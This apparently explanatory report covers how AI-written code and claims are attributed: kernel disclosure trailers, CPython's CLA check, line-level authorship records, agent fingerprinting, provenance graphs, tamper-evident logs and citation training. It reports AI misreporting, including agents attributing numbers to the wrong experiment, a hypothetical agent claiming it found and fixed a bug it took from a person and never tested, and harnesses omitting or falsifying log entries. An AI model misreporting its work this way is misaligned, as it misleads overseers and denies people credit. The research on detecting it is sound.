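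The search only finds commits that have the trailer, and some contributors leave it out, so a commit without it wasn't necessarily written by a person. Wiz discovered that after a squash merge, the trailer doesn't show much about any particular line. It also doesn't show how much the tool did. When ebassi asked whether a text editor's autocomplete should get an `Assisted-by` line, a developer who had cited Budgie's rule replied that it probably should if it wrote more than half the code.

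### How the Linux kernel changed its rule

Developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, argued about this publicly in 2026. By March, the project required contributors to disclose their use of coding assistants, and Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, wrote a patch to alert people who might have missed the rule. Contributors had to name the tool and model version in a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message, in the form `Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION`. The stated purpose was to track AI's role in kernel development.

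In July Jeff Layton, a kernel developer, proposed dropping the requirement. He argued, among other things, that not everyone followed it and that it advertised proprietary products (quoted in Pinchart, 2026). Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, answered the first point with "Then let's move to get people to follow it." The developer Theodore Ts'o objected only to requiring the model's name, because some contributors use unreleased models whose names are secret (discussion quoted in Carvalho Chehab, 2026).

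Brauner (2026) proposed a compromise, shortening the trailer to `Assisted-by: LLM`, and Corbet signed off on it. In an earlier draft of the patch, Brauner had argued that reviewers would still know from the short form to look carefully. The shorter trailer resolves the complaint about advertising, but it also makes it impossible to search for the work of one faulty model.

By October the maintainers had gone further. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes the Linux news site LWN as reporting that the requirement "will be removed". The maintainers still wanted to know how a patch was made, but suggested explaining it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) therefore makes the change sound more drastic than it was. Reports also differed on whether the change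 was final. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) describes it as a proposal.

If disclosure went in the cover letter, reviewers would have it when they need it, but people reading the code's history would have to find the old email. LPAR objects that nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI-generated code caused a defect. It also raises a copyright objection. US Copyright Office guidance asks applicants to claim only the human-written parts of a work, and LPAR infers that the kernel's licence will become unenforceable if nobody can identify those parts. That inference goes too far, because the kernel contains decades of code from before these tools existed. A trailer wouldn't identify the human-written lines within a mixed commit anyway.

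Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, answered critics of the change by comparing AI to compilers and text editors, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). The comparison works for responsibility, because programmers are accountable for the patches they submit whatever tools they used. It works less well for credit, because a compiler translates what the programmer wrote, while an agent can bring in an idea from a forum post that the programmer has never read.

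The kernel's rule on responsibility is stricter. Every patch needs a `Signed-off-by` line, in which the submitter legally certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add this line. Only a person can certify this, and that person must review the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Layton's patch, as quoted in a reply on the kernel mailing list (2026), would have deleted the section on `Assisted-by` and kept the one on `Signed-off-by`.

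### The CPython agreement that an agent can't sign

CPython, the main implementation of the Python language, asks for a similar promise but checks a different field for it. Contributors sign an agreement that gives the Python Software Foundation certain rights to their code, and a program called clabot checks that they have signed it. In March 2026, a contributor used GitHub's agent to work on a bug that made Python hang, and clabot blocked the pull request.

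The contributor thought the co-author line was to blame and asked about it in the forum thread *CLA Bot and AI Agents?*. A Python developer looked at the commit and found that GitHub's agent had listed itself as the author and the contributor as co-author. The agent had also added a third line with a link to its session log. clabot checks only the author field, and the agent named there can't sign a contract.

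The contributor got past the check by rewriting the commits under their own name. The developer called this the right solution for now and gave the same advice to users of Claude Code's web version, which also lists itself as the author by default. But the original commit described the work more accurately, because it separated agent from human and recorded where to find the log. The developer noted that the original would remain visible only until GitHub cleaned up its unused commits. The contributor had hesitated to remove the co-author line because doing so "didn't seem transparent".

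Other people in the thread thought the person's name belonged in the author field. One argued that the author should be whoever can be held responsible, and saw no point in emailing Copilot. Another thought contributors should submit only code they consider their own work. These are good rules for deciding who may submit code, but they use one field to record both who wrote the code and who is responsible for it. The kernel's separate `Signed-off-by` line avoids this, because a person can make the legal promise without claiming to have written the code. clabot could do something similar by accepting an agent as author if the person who opened the pull request has signed the agreement. The developer who found the cause also thought clabot could be improved, but warned that this would take care.

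The same developer warned against expecting much from the author field, saying "Git is not an identity system." Anyone can commit under the name of Python's creator, and GitHub will display that name. The project relies on reviewers to notice when a pull request contains commits by people who aren't involved in it.

### Recording authorship line by line

Two newer tools record more detail than a trailer can. Agent Trace is an open format that Cursor published in January 2026. Each record refers to a version of the code and labels ranges of lines in each file as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also include the model's name and a link to the conversation that produced the lines. git-ai is an open-source extension to Git. Coding agents that support it report their edits as they make them. At the next commit, git-ai identifies which of those lines are still there and stores the result in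 a *Git note*, an annotation that can be attached to a commit without changing its ID.

In the calendar example, the engineer might commit 30 changed lines, of which the agent wrote only the new check on line 12. An `Assisted-by` trailer would cover all 30 lines, but a line-level record would mark only line 12 as AI-written. A reader can later use blame to find the commit that last changed a line, then open that commit's record. If a person has since rewritten the line, blame leads to the newer commit and its record.

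A squash merge breaks this chain because the combined commit has a new ID and the notes are attached to the old ones. git-ai can rebuild its notes when Git rewrites commits on a computer running the extension. The merge button on GitHub's website squashes commits on GitHub's servers, so the project has to run git-ai there as an automatic job. Agent Trace leaves storage and the handling of rewritten history to the tools that adopt it. It does allow a fingerprint of each range's text, which can help locate code that has moved, but the fingerprint no longer matches once someone edits the code.

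The information can also disappear without a squash, because Git doesn't copy notes by default when someone clones a repository. If the engineer pastes a function from a chat window or uses an agent that doesn't report its edits, the agent's contribution is never recorded and the lines may look human-written. The engineer can also edit or delete the record, since their own computer produces it. These formats help a team that wants to keep honest records, but they can't catch a person who wants to hide an agent's work.

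With such a record, the faulty lines in Snowflake's repository would have had their own label, separate from the one on Copilot's repair of the other file. That might have answered the question Wiz left open, if the engineer's tools had supported the format in August 2025 and the record had survived the ten months until the merge.

### Recognising an agent from its pull request

If nobody recorded which agent wrote a pull request, its features may still identify the agent. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) used 33,580 pull requests by five known agents to train and test a classifier that predicts which agent wrote each one. The classifier used 41 measurements, such as the length of the description, the number of files changed and the share of comments in the code. The best version combined these into a prediction using a large set of small decision trees. Ghaleb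 trained it on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with a different fifth held out each time until every pull request had been in a test set.

The classifier's F1 score was 97.2%. F1 combines *precision*, the share of pull requests attributed to an agent that the agent actually wrote, and *recall*, the share of an agent's pull requests that the classifier attributed to it.

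| Agent | Pull requests | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | 21,793 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,967 | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Devin | 4,822 | 93% | 96% | 94% |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 88% | 83% | 85% |
| Claude Code | 458 | 82% | 57% | 67% |

The overall score weights each agent by its number of pull requests, and Codex wrote almost two thirds of them. If all five agents count equally, the average F1 is only about 89%. The classifier missed 43% of Claude Code's 458 pull requests and attributed 137 of them to Devin.

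The strongest clue was how often an agent wrote commit messages of more than one line, which accounted for 44.7% of the classifier's feature importance. Code style mattered much less. This makes the method fragile, because a squash merge or a developer who writes their own messages removes the best evidence. Ghaleb also doesn't mention keeping each repository's pull requests together when splitting the data, so the classifier may have learned some projects' habits along with the agents'.

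Ghaleb suggests that maintainers could use such models to flag undisclosed AI work, but didn't test this. All the pull requests in the study came from five agents, so the classifier always had to pick one of them and would name an agent even if a person had written the pull request alone. Reliable human examples are hard to get. The dataset that Ghaleb used also has 6,618 pull requests labelled as human, but some of those developers may have used agents under their own accounts.

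Even a good detector of AI-written code would produce many false accusations. Ghaleb cites earlier work that distinguished ChatGPT's code from human code with 93% accuracy. If a detector were that accurate for both kinds of code, and agents wrote one in ten pull requests, then out of 1,000 pull requests it would correctly flag 93 of the 100 by agents and wrongly flag 63 of the 900 by people. About four in ten flags would be wrong. Agents have also changed since Ghaleb's data were collected in 2025, and the study didn't test whether their habits last. A flag is a reason to ask a contributor how they made the change, but it shouldn't be enough to reject it.

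### Crediting the person whose idea it was

None of these records mentions Dana. The author field names the engineer or the agent, the trailer names the tool, and a line-level record marks the new check as AI. The classifier might identify Claude Code as the author of the pull request. All of these methods distinguish human from machine, but Dana, who made the diagnosis, never touched the repository. Agent Trace's specification also explicitly excludes the question of which training data influenced the code.

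The Linux kernel has had a way to credit people like Dana since long before coding agents. Its guide to submitting patches defines `Reported-by` for people who find a bug and `Suggested-by` for people who contribute the idea behind a patch. Contributors should ask permission before using `Suggested-by`, especially if the idea wasn't posted in public. In the kernel's style, the calendar fix could end like this:

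```
Suggested-by: Dana
Link: <address of the issue thread>
Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: <the engineer>
```

The first two lines would have given Dana credit and led later readers to the thread. Some open-source projects follow a convention called All Contributors, which also credits people for ideas and bug reports, but it lists them on the project's front page without connecting them to a particular change.

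Any project could adopt `Suggested-by` today, because Git accepts any label. It is harder to know that Dana deserves it. A programmer who reads the thread and writes the fix knows whose idea it was, but an engineer who reads only the agent's closing message doesn't. The agent had Dana's name and the address of her reply in its context during the run, so its operator could instruct it to add both lines automatically. Someone would still have to check the name against the log of the run, since an agent that claims another person's diagnosis as its own could also credit the wrong person.

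## Agent logs: tracing each reported claim to its source

Checking a credit line against the log of a run requires finding the step that supports it. This takes minutes for a one-line fix, but an agent that writes a research paper may report hundreds of numbers and leave thousands of results in its files. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) built a program to trace such numbers and labelled a sample of them by hand. Most of the unsupported numbers in the sample appeared in the agents' files, but as the result of a different experiment, measure or run.

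### Numbers from the wrong experiment

The papers came from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which agents write follow-ups to recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. Nine agents each attempted 15 problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged each of the 135 submissions four times. Only 21 passed the integrity check, and commentators tended to describe the failures as fabrication.

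Alfaqeeh and colleagues went through all 540 judgments and found few signs of outright cheating, such as results typed directly into the code. The judge had mostly objected that a paper didn't match the work. One paper, for example, reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320.

They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the three closest matches in the agent's result files, and could open other files. Forty-five turned out to be settings or extraction errors. The other 211 fell into three groups:

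| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, measure or run | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the available files supports the value | 6 |

A number is *misattributed* if the agent computed it but reported it for the wrong thing, and *fabricated* if no experiment produced it. One paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as its new method's score. Another reported an overhead factor of 1.57, but the 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds.

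Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) had a wrong source. Weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers lowers the share to 81%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that misattribution is the typical failure in this benchmark.

One of their control tests weakens that conclusion. They made 1,351 reported numbers wrong by shifting each one by seven units in its last decimal place, then searched the agent's files for the altered numbers. About 88% appeared somewhere in the files, because the files contain so many values. An invented number would therefore usually have a match too, and an annotator could label it "wrong source". If all 53 unsupported numbers were invented, about 47 would match by chance, which is the number the study found.

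The comparison is rough, since the altered numbers came from both supported and unsupported claims. Still, some of the examples are too specific to be coincidences. In one, the paper gave 0.045 as a method's error, and the file listed 0.0453 as the standard deviation of the same kind of error in another run. So misattribution does happen, but the study doesn't establish that it is more common than fabrication. To find out, the researchers could mix altered numbers in with the real ones and count how often annotators find an equally plausible wrong source for the altered ones.

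The agent didn't necessarily fabricate the six numbers that the annotators couldn't find. Some came from earlier literature, and the agent may have computed others without saving them.

### How the checker works

Because so many wrong values occur in the files, a program that only checks whether a number is there is nearly useless. In the labelled samples, such a test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built also tests whether the match is about the right thing:

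1. It extracts each number from the paper, along with the words around it or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. It finds every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to the same value. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number in the agent's prose isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. It scores each match by the words that the two contexts share.
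4. It repeats the search with ten slightly altered values. If any of them scores as well as the real number, the match could be a coincidence and the checker doesn't certify it.

If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E the set of words attached to the file entry, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| · |C|).

Suppose the sentence has eight relevant words, the entry has four, and they share three. Together they have nine different words, so the score is 3/√(9 × 8) ≈ 0.35, which is above the checker's minimum of 0.12.

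In one paper, the sentence "the high-density half-chain entropy rises ... to 0.8749 bits" matched a file entry called `half_chain_entropy_bits` with the value 0.87487. The match scored 0.38, higher than all ten altered values, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which occurs 24 times in the agent's files. The best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, and the checker rightly did not certify the number.

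The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and the annotators judged 78 of those traceable (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%). On submissions that the researchers drew after fixing the rules, the checker was right on 27 of 29. Two annotators independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 45, giving a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89. Kappa was 0.75 before the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules. Both annotators belonged to the research team.

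The checker achieves this precision by leaving most numbers undecided. It accepted only 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers, but 80 of the 126 it didn't certify were traceable, so treating "not certified" as "false" would be wrong more often than right. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted nearly all the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 47 with a wrong source. Among the labelled numbers not used for tuning, both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. Requiring both to agree therefore lets through fewer wrong numbers than either alone, but it misses almost half of the traceable ones.

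The researchers also ran the checker on 99 whole submissions. On average it certified 76% of the numbers from OpenAI's Astra agent and 63% from its Sol agent, but only 8% to 17% from each of the other seven. The researchers argue that the gap reflects how traceable the numbers are, because in the labelled sample the checker found about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the others. But they had chosen about 40% of each submission's sample from certified numbers, which brings those two rates closer together. If the checker really found only half of Sol's traceable numbers, it could hardly have certified 63% of all Sol's numbers. Some of the gap may arise because some agents give their results clearer names.

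### Provenance graphs

The checker has to guess which result a sentence refers to because nobody recorded the connection when the agent wrote it. A *provenance graph* records these connections as the agent works. The standard vocabulary for these graphs is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013.

PROV has three main kinds of node. An *entity* is a thing, such as a document or a data set. An *activity* is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is whoever or whatever bears some responsibility for an activity, which can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains the relations between them with a newspaper chart of crime figures that a blogger suspects is wrong:

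| Relation | Example |
| --- | --- |
| used | Combining the figures by region used a government data set |
| was generated by | The chart was generated by the drawing step |
| was derived from | The chart was derived from the data set |
| was associated with | The drawing step was associated with Derek |
| was attributed to | The chart was attributed to Derek |
| acted on behalf of | Derek acted on behalf of Chart Generators Inc |

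The blogger can follow these relations backwards to see who made the chart and which data went into it. "Was derived from" is stronger than "used", since it means the new thing exists, or is as it is, at least partly because of the old one.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to language-model agents by adding node types for AI agents, tool calls, model calls, prompts and responses. A programmer adds a one-line marker above each tool's code and wraps the model, and the software then records their inputs and outputs.

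Their test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model scores the possible settings and GPT-4o picks one, and that decision becomes part of the input for the next layer. If the decision for layer 2 looks wrong, a user can trace it back to the prompt, the scores and the sensor data, or forward to every later decision it affected. The researchers demonstrated five queries of this kind on an imitation of the workflow, which was still under development. They didn't measure how complete the graph was or how much the recording slowed the work.

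A 2026 design from Argonne National Laboratory adds the link that the checker has to guess. In *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose storing each claim in a paper as its own record, linked to the result meant to support it and to the outcome of any check. If a draft claims a gain of 4.2 percentage points and the experiment log shows a smaller one, a reviewer could find the mismatch by querying for unsupported claims. The resulting graph can be exported to PROV. The design is so far only a specification, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that nobody had built or tested its number checker.

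*AgentTrails* (2026) instead reconstructs the graph afterwards from ordinary logs, so it also works for runs that nobody set up for tracing. None of these systems has been shown to recover the full chain from source to claim reliably. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 works in *From Agent Traces to Trust* and found no benchmark that tests this ability.

### The calendar report checked against a graph

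Suppose the calendar agent reads Dana's reply, an old commit that changed the date parser, and a documentation page about the export format. It runs the export test, which crashes. It then adds the check to the export file and writes its report. In PROV's terms, the main relations are:

```
export test       used                  old export file
crash message     was generated by      export test
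edit              used                  Dana's reply, old commit,

documentation page, crash message,

old export file
new export file   was generated by      edit
new export file   was derived from      old export file
edit              was associated with   calendar agent
calendar agent    acted on behalf of    engineer
Dana's reply      was attributed to     Dana
```

A reader can now compare three sentences from the report with the graph:

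| Sentence in the report | Evidence in the graph | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Exporting an event with no end time crashes the program." | The crash message from the test | Supported |
| "The date parser began returning an empty value for such events in an earlier commit." | The old commit | Supported |
| "I identified and fixed the root cause." | Dana's reply already named the cause; the only test ran before the edit | Claims too much |

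In the third sentence, "identified" credits the agent with Dana's work, because the agent had her diagnosis before it ran or edited anything. "Fixed" is unproven, because the test used the old export file and so only gives evidence of the bug. A program that only checked whether a test had been run would have missed this, just as a search for a matching number misses a misattributed result. An accurate report would read: "Added the check Dana proposed in the issue thread; not yet tested."

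Some relations in such a graph are more reliable than others, and Wang and colleagues separate them by origin. The harness can *record* automatically that the edit used a file and generated a new one. Someone has to *infer* that the new check derives from Dana's reply, for example by comparing the two texts. A relation to a source the agent names in its report is only *declared*, and this is the weakest kind because an agent can cite a page that doesn't support its statement.

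### Credit within a team of agents

Now suppose the company divides the work. A search agent reads the thread and tells a coding agent, "The fault is in the date parser." The coding agent adds the check and sends a summary to a third agent, which writes the report. The search agent left out Dana's name, so the third agent can't credit her even if instructed to. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort carried the same risk on a much larger scale, since Codex passed summaries of useful ideas between groups of agents.

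A shared graph would preserve the connection from the report back through the summary, the edit and the search agent's message to Dana's reply. PROV can also record who assigned the work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which each subagent acts on behalf of the team's coordinating agent, which acts on behalf of people.

A graph alone is not enough to divide the credit between the agents. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compares methods for dividing credit when training a team. One method is to measure how much worse the team does without a given agent. Suppose the search and coding agents together fix the bug in 90 of 100 runs, the coding agent alone in 60, and the search agent alone in none. The search agent then gets credit for 30 successes and the coding agent for 90, which adds up to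 120 when the team had only 90.

The *Shapley value* avoids this double counting. It is the average of what an agent contributes when it joins the team, taken over every possible joining order. The search agent contributes 0 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so it gets 15. The coding agent contributes 60 if it comes first and 90 if it comes second, so it gets 75. The shares add up to 90. With many agents, however, this method needs far more runs than the simpler one, which also worked better on the stricter measures in the paper's experiments.

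Both calculations leave out Dana because she wasn't part of the team. If we count her reply as a third contributor, and only the search agent would have found it, the Shapley shares become 10 for Dana, 10 for the search agent and 70 for the coding agent. These shares may be useful for training agents, but the report should name Dana however small her share is.

Removing an agent can also put the rest of the team in a situation it would not normally face. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) therefore examines restarting the team from a recorded point. This requires a log of the exact messages up to that point and access to the same models.

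### What even a good log can't show

A log begins with the first prompt, so if the model learned Dana's diagnosis in training, even a complete and accurate graph might have no path to her.

A log also can't show whether the agent needed what it read. A model usually receives the whole conversation so far each time it is called, so the harness would record that the edit used the documentation page as well as Dana's reply, even if the page made no difference. Wang and colleagues classify dependence as something people can only infer, for example by rerunning the agent without the source.

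Third, some steps leave no entry in the log. An agent might run a script that downloads forty pages and prints a single line. A harness that records only tool calls and their output would store the command and that line, but not the pages. The operator could record the pages too by sending all network traffic through a program that saves them.

### Who should write the log

The harness should write the log because readers will use it partly to check the agent's own account. In the planted-hint experiments, models often didn't mention hints they had used. The harness can save Dana's reply when it arrives, before the model can summarise it or leave out her name.

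But a harness can also leave parts of a run out of its log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hearsay* that SWE-agent, one of the best-known research harnesses, did this in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. When the model sent several tool calls at once, or one with an invalid argument, the harness rejected the reply and asked for another. It saved neither the original reply nor the rejection, and nothing in the finished log showed that they were missing.

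Careful reading does not reliably find such problems. Dai and colleagues removed, added or changed one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether the record had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Groups of three human readers, voting by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. Cursor's blind audit of coding trajectories also relied on a model reading the records. That is reasonable when the auditor runs the harness and has no reason to alter the records. It is less convincing when a company reads its own records to settle a dispute with an outsider.

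Dai and colleagues address this with a second record that the harness can't write to. One part saves every message between the harness and the model, and another records which processes ran and which files changed. A program then compares the two records. Anything missing from the harness's record is an omission, and anything found only there is an invention or a change. With rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations on the GPT-5.5 runs and wrongly flagged none of the 84 untouched records as containing invented material.

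They also built a harness that reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and in the copy of the messages. The process record still had the test's true exit code, which exposed the false report in all 11 runs where a test failed.

Someone who controls both records could still change them together. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the model's provider kept its own copies of all 708 calls, and they matched the second record exactly. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, that safeguard would be missing, because OpenAI both ran the agents and provided the model.

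The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, objects that the rule doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Zhao wants anyone who makes a claim about an agent to state in advance what the claim covers, which records would prove it and who writes those records. For a claim that an agent solved a problem without outside help, the most important record would be a list of everything the agent read, kept by a program that the agent and its harness can't bypass.

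### Hash chains and signatures

A *hash chain* makes later changes to a log visible. As a short number computed from a text, a hash changes if anyone edits even one letter. For entry *n*, the logging program computes

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, contents of entry n),

where H is the hash function and hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before. If someone later deletes Dana's reply from entry 1, its hash changes and no longer fits entry 2. To hide the deletion, they would have to recompute every later hash.

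Whoever holds the whole log can do that. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore recommends storing the latest hash where the operator can't change it. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a stronger version in which several independent witnesses sign each new checkpoint, so the operator can't show different logs to different people. A digital signature adds evidence of whose key approved an entry, as it does for a commit.

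None of this proves that the log was true or complete when written. Dai and colleagues made a harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a fabricated sentence in 14 others. All 28 false records passed the harness's own hash-chain check, but the researchers detected every one by comparing it with the second record.

Zhao explains why a better signature can't solve this. Suppose an agent sends three permitted emails and logs them. Now suppose it also sends a forbidden fourth and doesn't log it. The log is the same in both cases, so no test of the log alone can distinguish them. A separate record at the mail server would show the fourth email. In the calendar case, the equivalent would be the company network's record of pages visited.

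*HANSARD* (2026) proposes numbering log entries in separate sequences for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory changes and delegated tasks, so that a lost entry leaves a visible gap. This can't reveal an action that bypassed the numbering.

### Storage and privacy

Agent logs can be much larger than the work they document. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) found that one task in a company's price-quoting system left 131 MB on disk, of which only 2.6 MB was the finished work. The median task left 715 KB. They also compared eight agent frameworks on the same tasks. Among the five that saved data and answered every question correctly, the amount saved varied by a factor of 15.7.

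Much of the data in agent logs is repeated. Some frameworks save the whole conversation again at every step, and in one test, checking the same 2 KB file 200 times left 323 MB of saved data. Yu and colleagues cut storage by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7 by storing each distinct piece once and referring back to it, without losing any history that could be reconstructed from the original logs. Keeping a second record to check the first takes more space. The one Dai and colleagues kept was 2.78 times the size of the records it checked, though they calculate that 1.08 times would be enough.

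Large graphs are also slow to search while an agent is waiting to act. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests keeping full records of risky actions and summaries of the rest. For questions of credit, entries that bring in other people's text are the most important to keep in full, because a summary could leave out a name or idea that someone later asks about.

Those entries can also be the most private. A full log may contain customer data, passwords or an unpublished proof. The method in *aiAuthZ* erases old contents but keeps their hashes, so the chain can still be checked. Such a hash could also help settle who contributed what. A mathematician with a copy of a draft could compute its hash and show that the exact text had been in the log, without anyone opening other users' conversations. This comparison fails if the stored text differs by even one character. Hashes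 also protect short texts poorly, since anyone who can read the log could hash likely guesses until one matches.

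## Training models to cite the sources they use

A good log lets others trace an agent's claim to its source, but they would have less to trace if the model named its sources itself. Miller wondered whether OpenAI's model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it couldn't find the right citation. Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Researchers have tried training models to cite documents they can read during the run and to cite from memory. They have also built tools that search the training data after the model answers. Most of this research measures whether a citation supports a statement, though a source can support a statement without having contributed to it.

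### Precision and recall

Suppose a user asks the calendar agent what caused the crash. The agent can read the bug report, Dana's reply and a documentation page about the export format, and it answers in three sentences:

| Sentence | Cited documents | Do they support it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Exporting an event with no end time crashes the program." | Bug report | Yes |
| "The date parser returns an empty value for such events." | Dana's reply, documentation page | Only Dana's reply does |
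| "One extra check before the export stops the crash." | Documentation page | No |

*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines *citation precision* as the share of citations that support their claim. Here two of the four citations do, so precision is 50%. *Citation recall* is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Here two of the three claims are fully supported, so recall is 67%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 57%.

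An agent can easily score high on one measure while scoring low on the other. If it cited only the bug report after the first sentence, precision would be 100% and recall 33%. If it cited all three documents after every sentence, recall would be 100% but precision would be 33%, assuming only one document supports each sentence.

### SelfCite: rewarding a citation by removing it

Training a model to cite well usually requires many examples with correct citations, which people or expensive models have to write. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, calculate a reward from the model's own probabilities instead. They number every sentence in the context, and the model puts the numbers of its sources after each statement. The reward for a citation is

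log p(answer | cited text) − log p(answer | context without cited text).

It is high if the cited text alone makes the statement likely and the rest of the context doesn't. Suppose the model cites Dana's reply for the sentence about the date parser, and the probability of writing that exact sentence is:

| Text the model can read | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| All three documents | 0.20 |
| Only Dana's reply | 0.16 |
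| Everything except Dana's reply | 0.002 |

With natural logarithms, the reward is ln 0.16 − ln 0.002 = ln 80 ≈ 4.38, which is the sum of two scores. Removing Dana's reply from the full context divides the probability by 100, which gives a *necessity* score of ln 100 ≈ 4.61. Keeping only her reply multiplies the full-context probability by 0.8, which gives a *sufficiency* score of ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22. The probability with all three documents appears in both scores and cancels when they are added.

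If the model cites the documentation page instead, the probability might be 0.004 with only that page and 0.19 without it. The reward is then about −3.9, so training would steer the model towards citing Dana's reply.

The formula can reward unnecessary citations. Suppose the model cites both documents, which together give a probability of 0.17, and removing both leaves 0.002. The reward is now ln 85 ≈ 4.44, slightly higher than for Dana's reply alone, although the documentation page supports nothing. When Chuang and colleagues trained a model on the highest-scoring citations without correcting for this, it learned to cite more text, and precision on one test set fell from 77.9% to 62.9%. They fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to rejected citations that were shorter than the preferred ones, so that length no longer distinguished good examples from bad ones. Precision then rose to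 82.3%.

They started from a model with 8 billion parameters, already trained to cite on 45,000 annotated examples. The model generated ten possible citations for each statement, and they used the reward to pick the best. This raised the average F1 score on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents, from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer the selected citations gave 77.9 without the extra sampling, and combining both gave 79.1. GPT-4o, given only a prompt with an example, scored 65.6. The training barely changed the correctness of the answers.

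Chuang and colleagues want models to cite the text they actually used, and their reward is a reasonable attempt to measure that. But LongBench-Cite uses GPT-4o to judge whether the cited text supports the statement. The 5.3-point improvement is therefore evidence that the citations support the statements better, but it doesn't directly measure whether the model used the cited text.

### Source-aware training: citing from memory

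SelfCite can't help if the model learned Dana's diagnosis in training and never opens the thread. For such cases, *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each training document an identifier that the model learns along with the text.

Researchers tested the idea on 100,000 short documents about invented people. One document includes the fact that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams, and its identifier, `bro-goo-aus-joh`, is made from the surnames in it. They first trained a small existing model, with 1.1 billion parameters, on all the documents and their identifiers. Then they trained it to answer questions and name the right document for half of the collection, and tested it with questions about the other half.

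When the identifier appeared only once, at the end of each document, the model could hardly name the source of any fact, probably because it had learned to connect the identifier with the whole document. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and for 47.3% of those answers its first choice of document was right. However, the repetition increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. An alternative that avoided the repetition was to give the identifier once and train the model to recite the rest of the document before naming it.

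Huang and colleagues tried this on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and a set of fictional documents that the model couldn't have seen before, using titles as identifiers. It mostly failed. Adding the title to each piece of text gave a citation precision of only 2.4% on the scientific papers, and repeating it after each fact gave 2.5%. Real questions often paraphrase a document or combine facts from different parts of it, whereas the invented biographies always stated a fact in the same form.

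Their solution was to have language models write exercises about the documents. Some name a document and ask what it contains. Others ask a question that draws on several documents, and the model has to answer and cite them. The exercises contained seven times as much text as the documents themselves. Precision rose on every test for models of both sizes:

| Source of the questions | 3 billion parameters: titles only | With exercises | 7 billion parameters: titles only | With exercises |
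| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 17.1% | 23.9% | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 7.1% | 19.7% | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 1.1% | 20.0% | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Fictional documents | 1.8% | 10.5% | 2.4% | 24.4% |

A model with 14 billion parameters did better still, and citations kept improving when the exercises reached 16 times the length of the original text. Repeating the documents more often didn't improve citations. In a test on the fictional documents alone, the model could name the title of 27.0% of documents after reading their full text, and extra repetition raised this to 74.6%. But its accuracy in naming the source of its own answer to a question fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With the exercises, that accuracy reached 54.2%.

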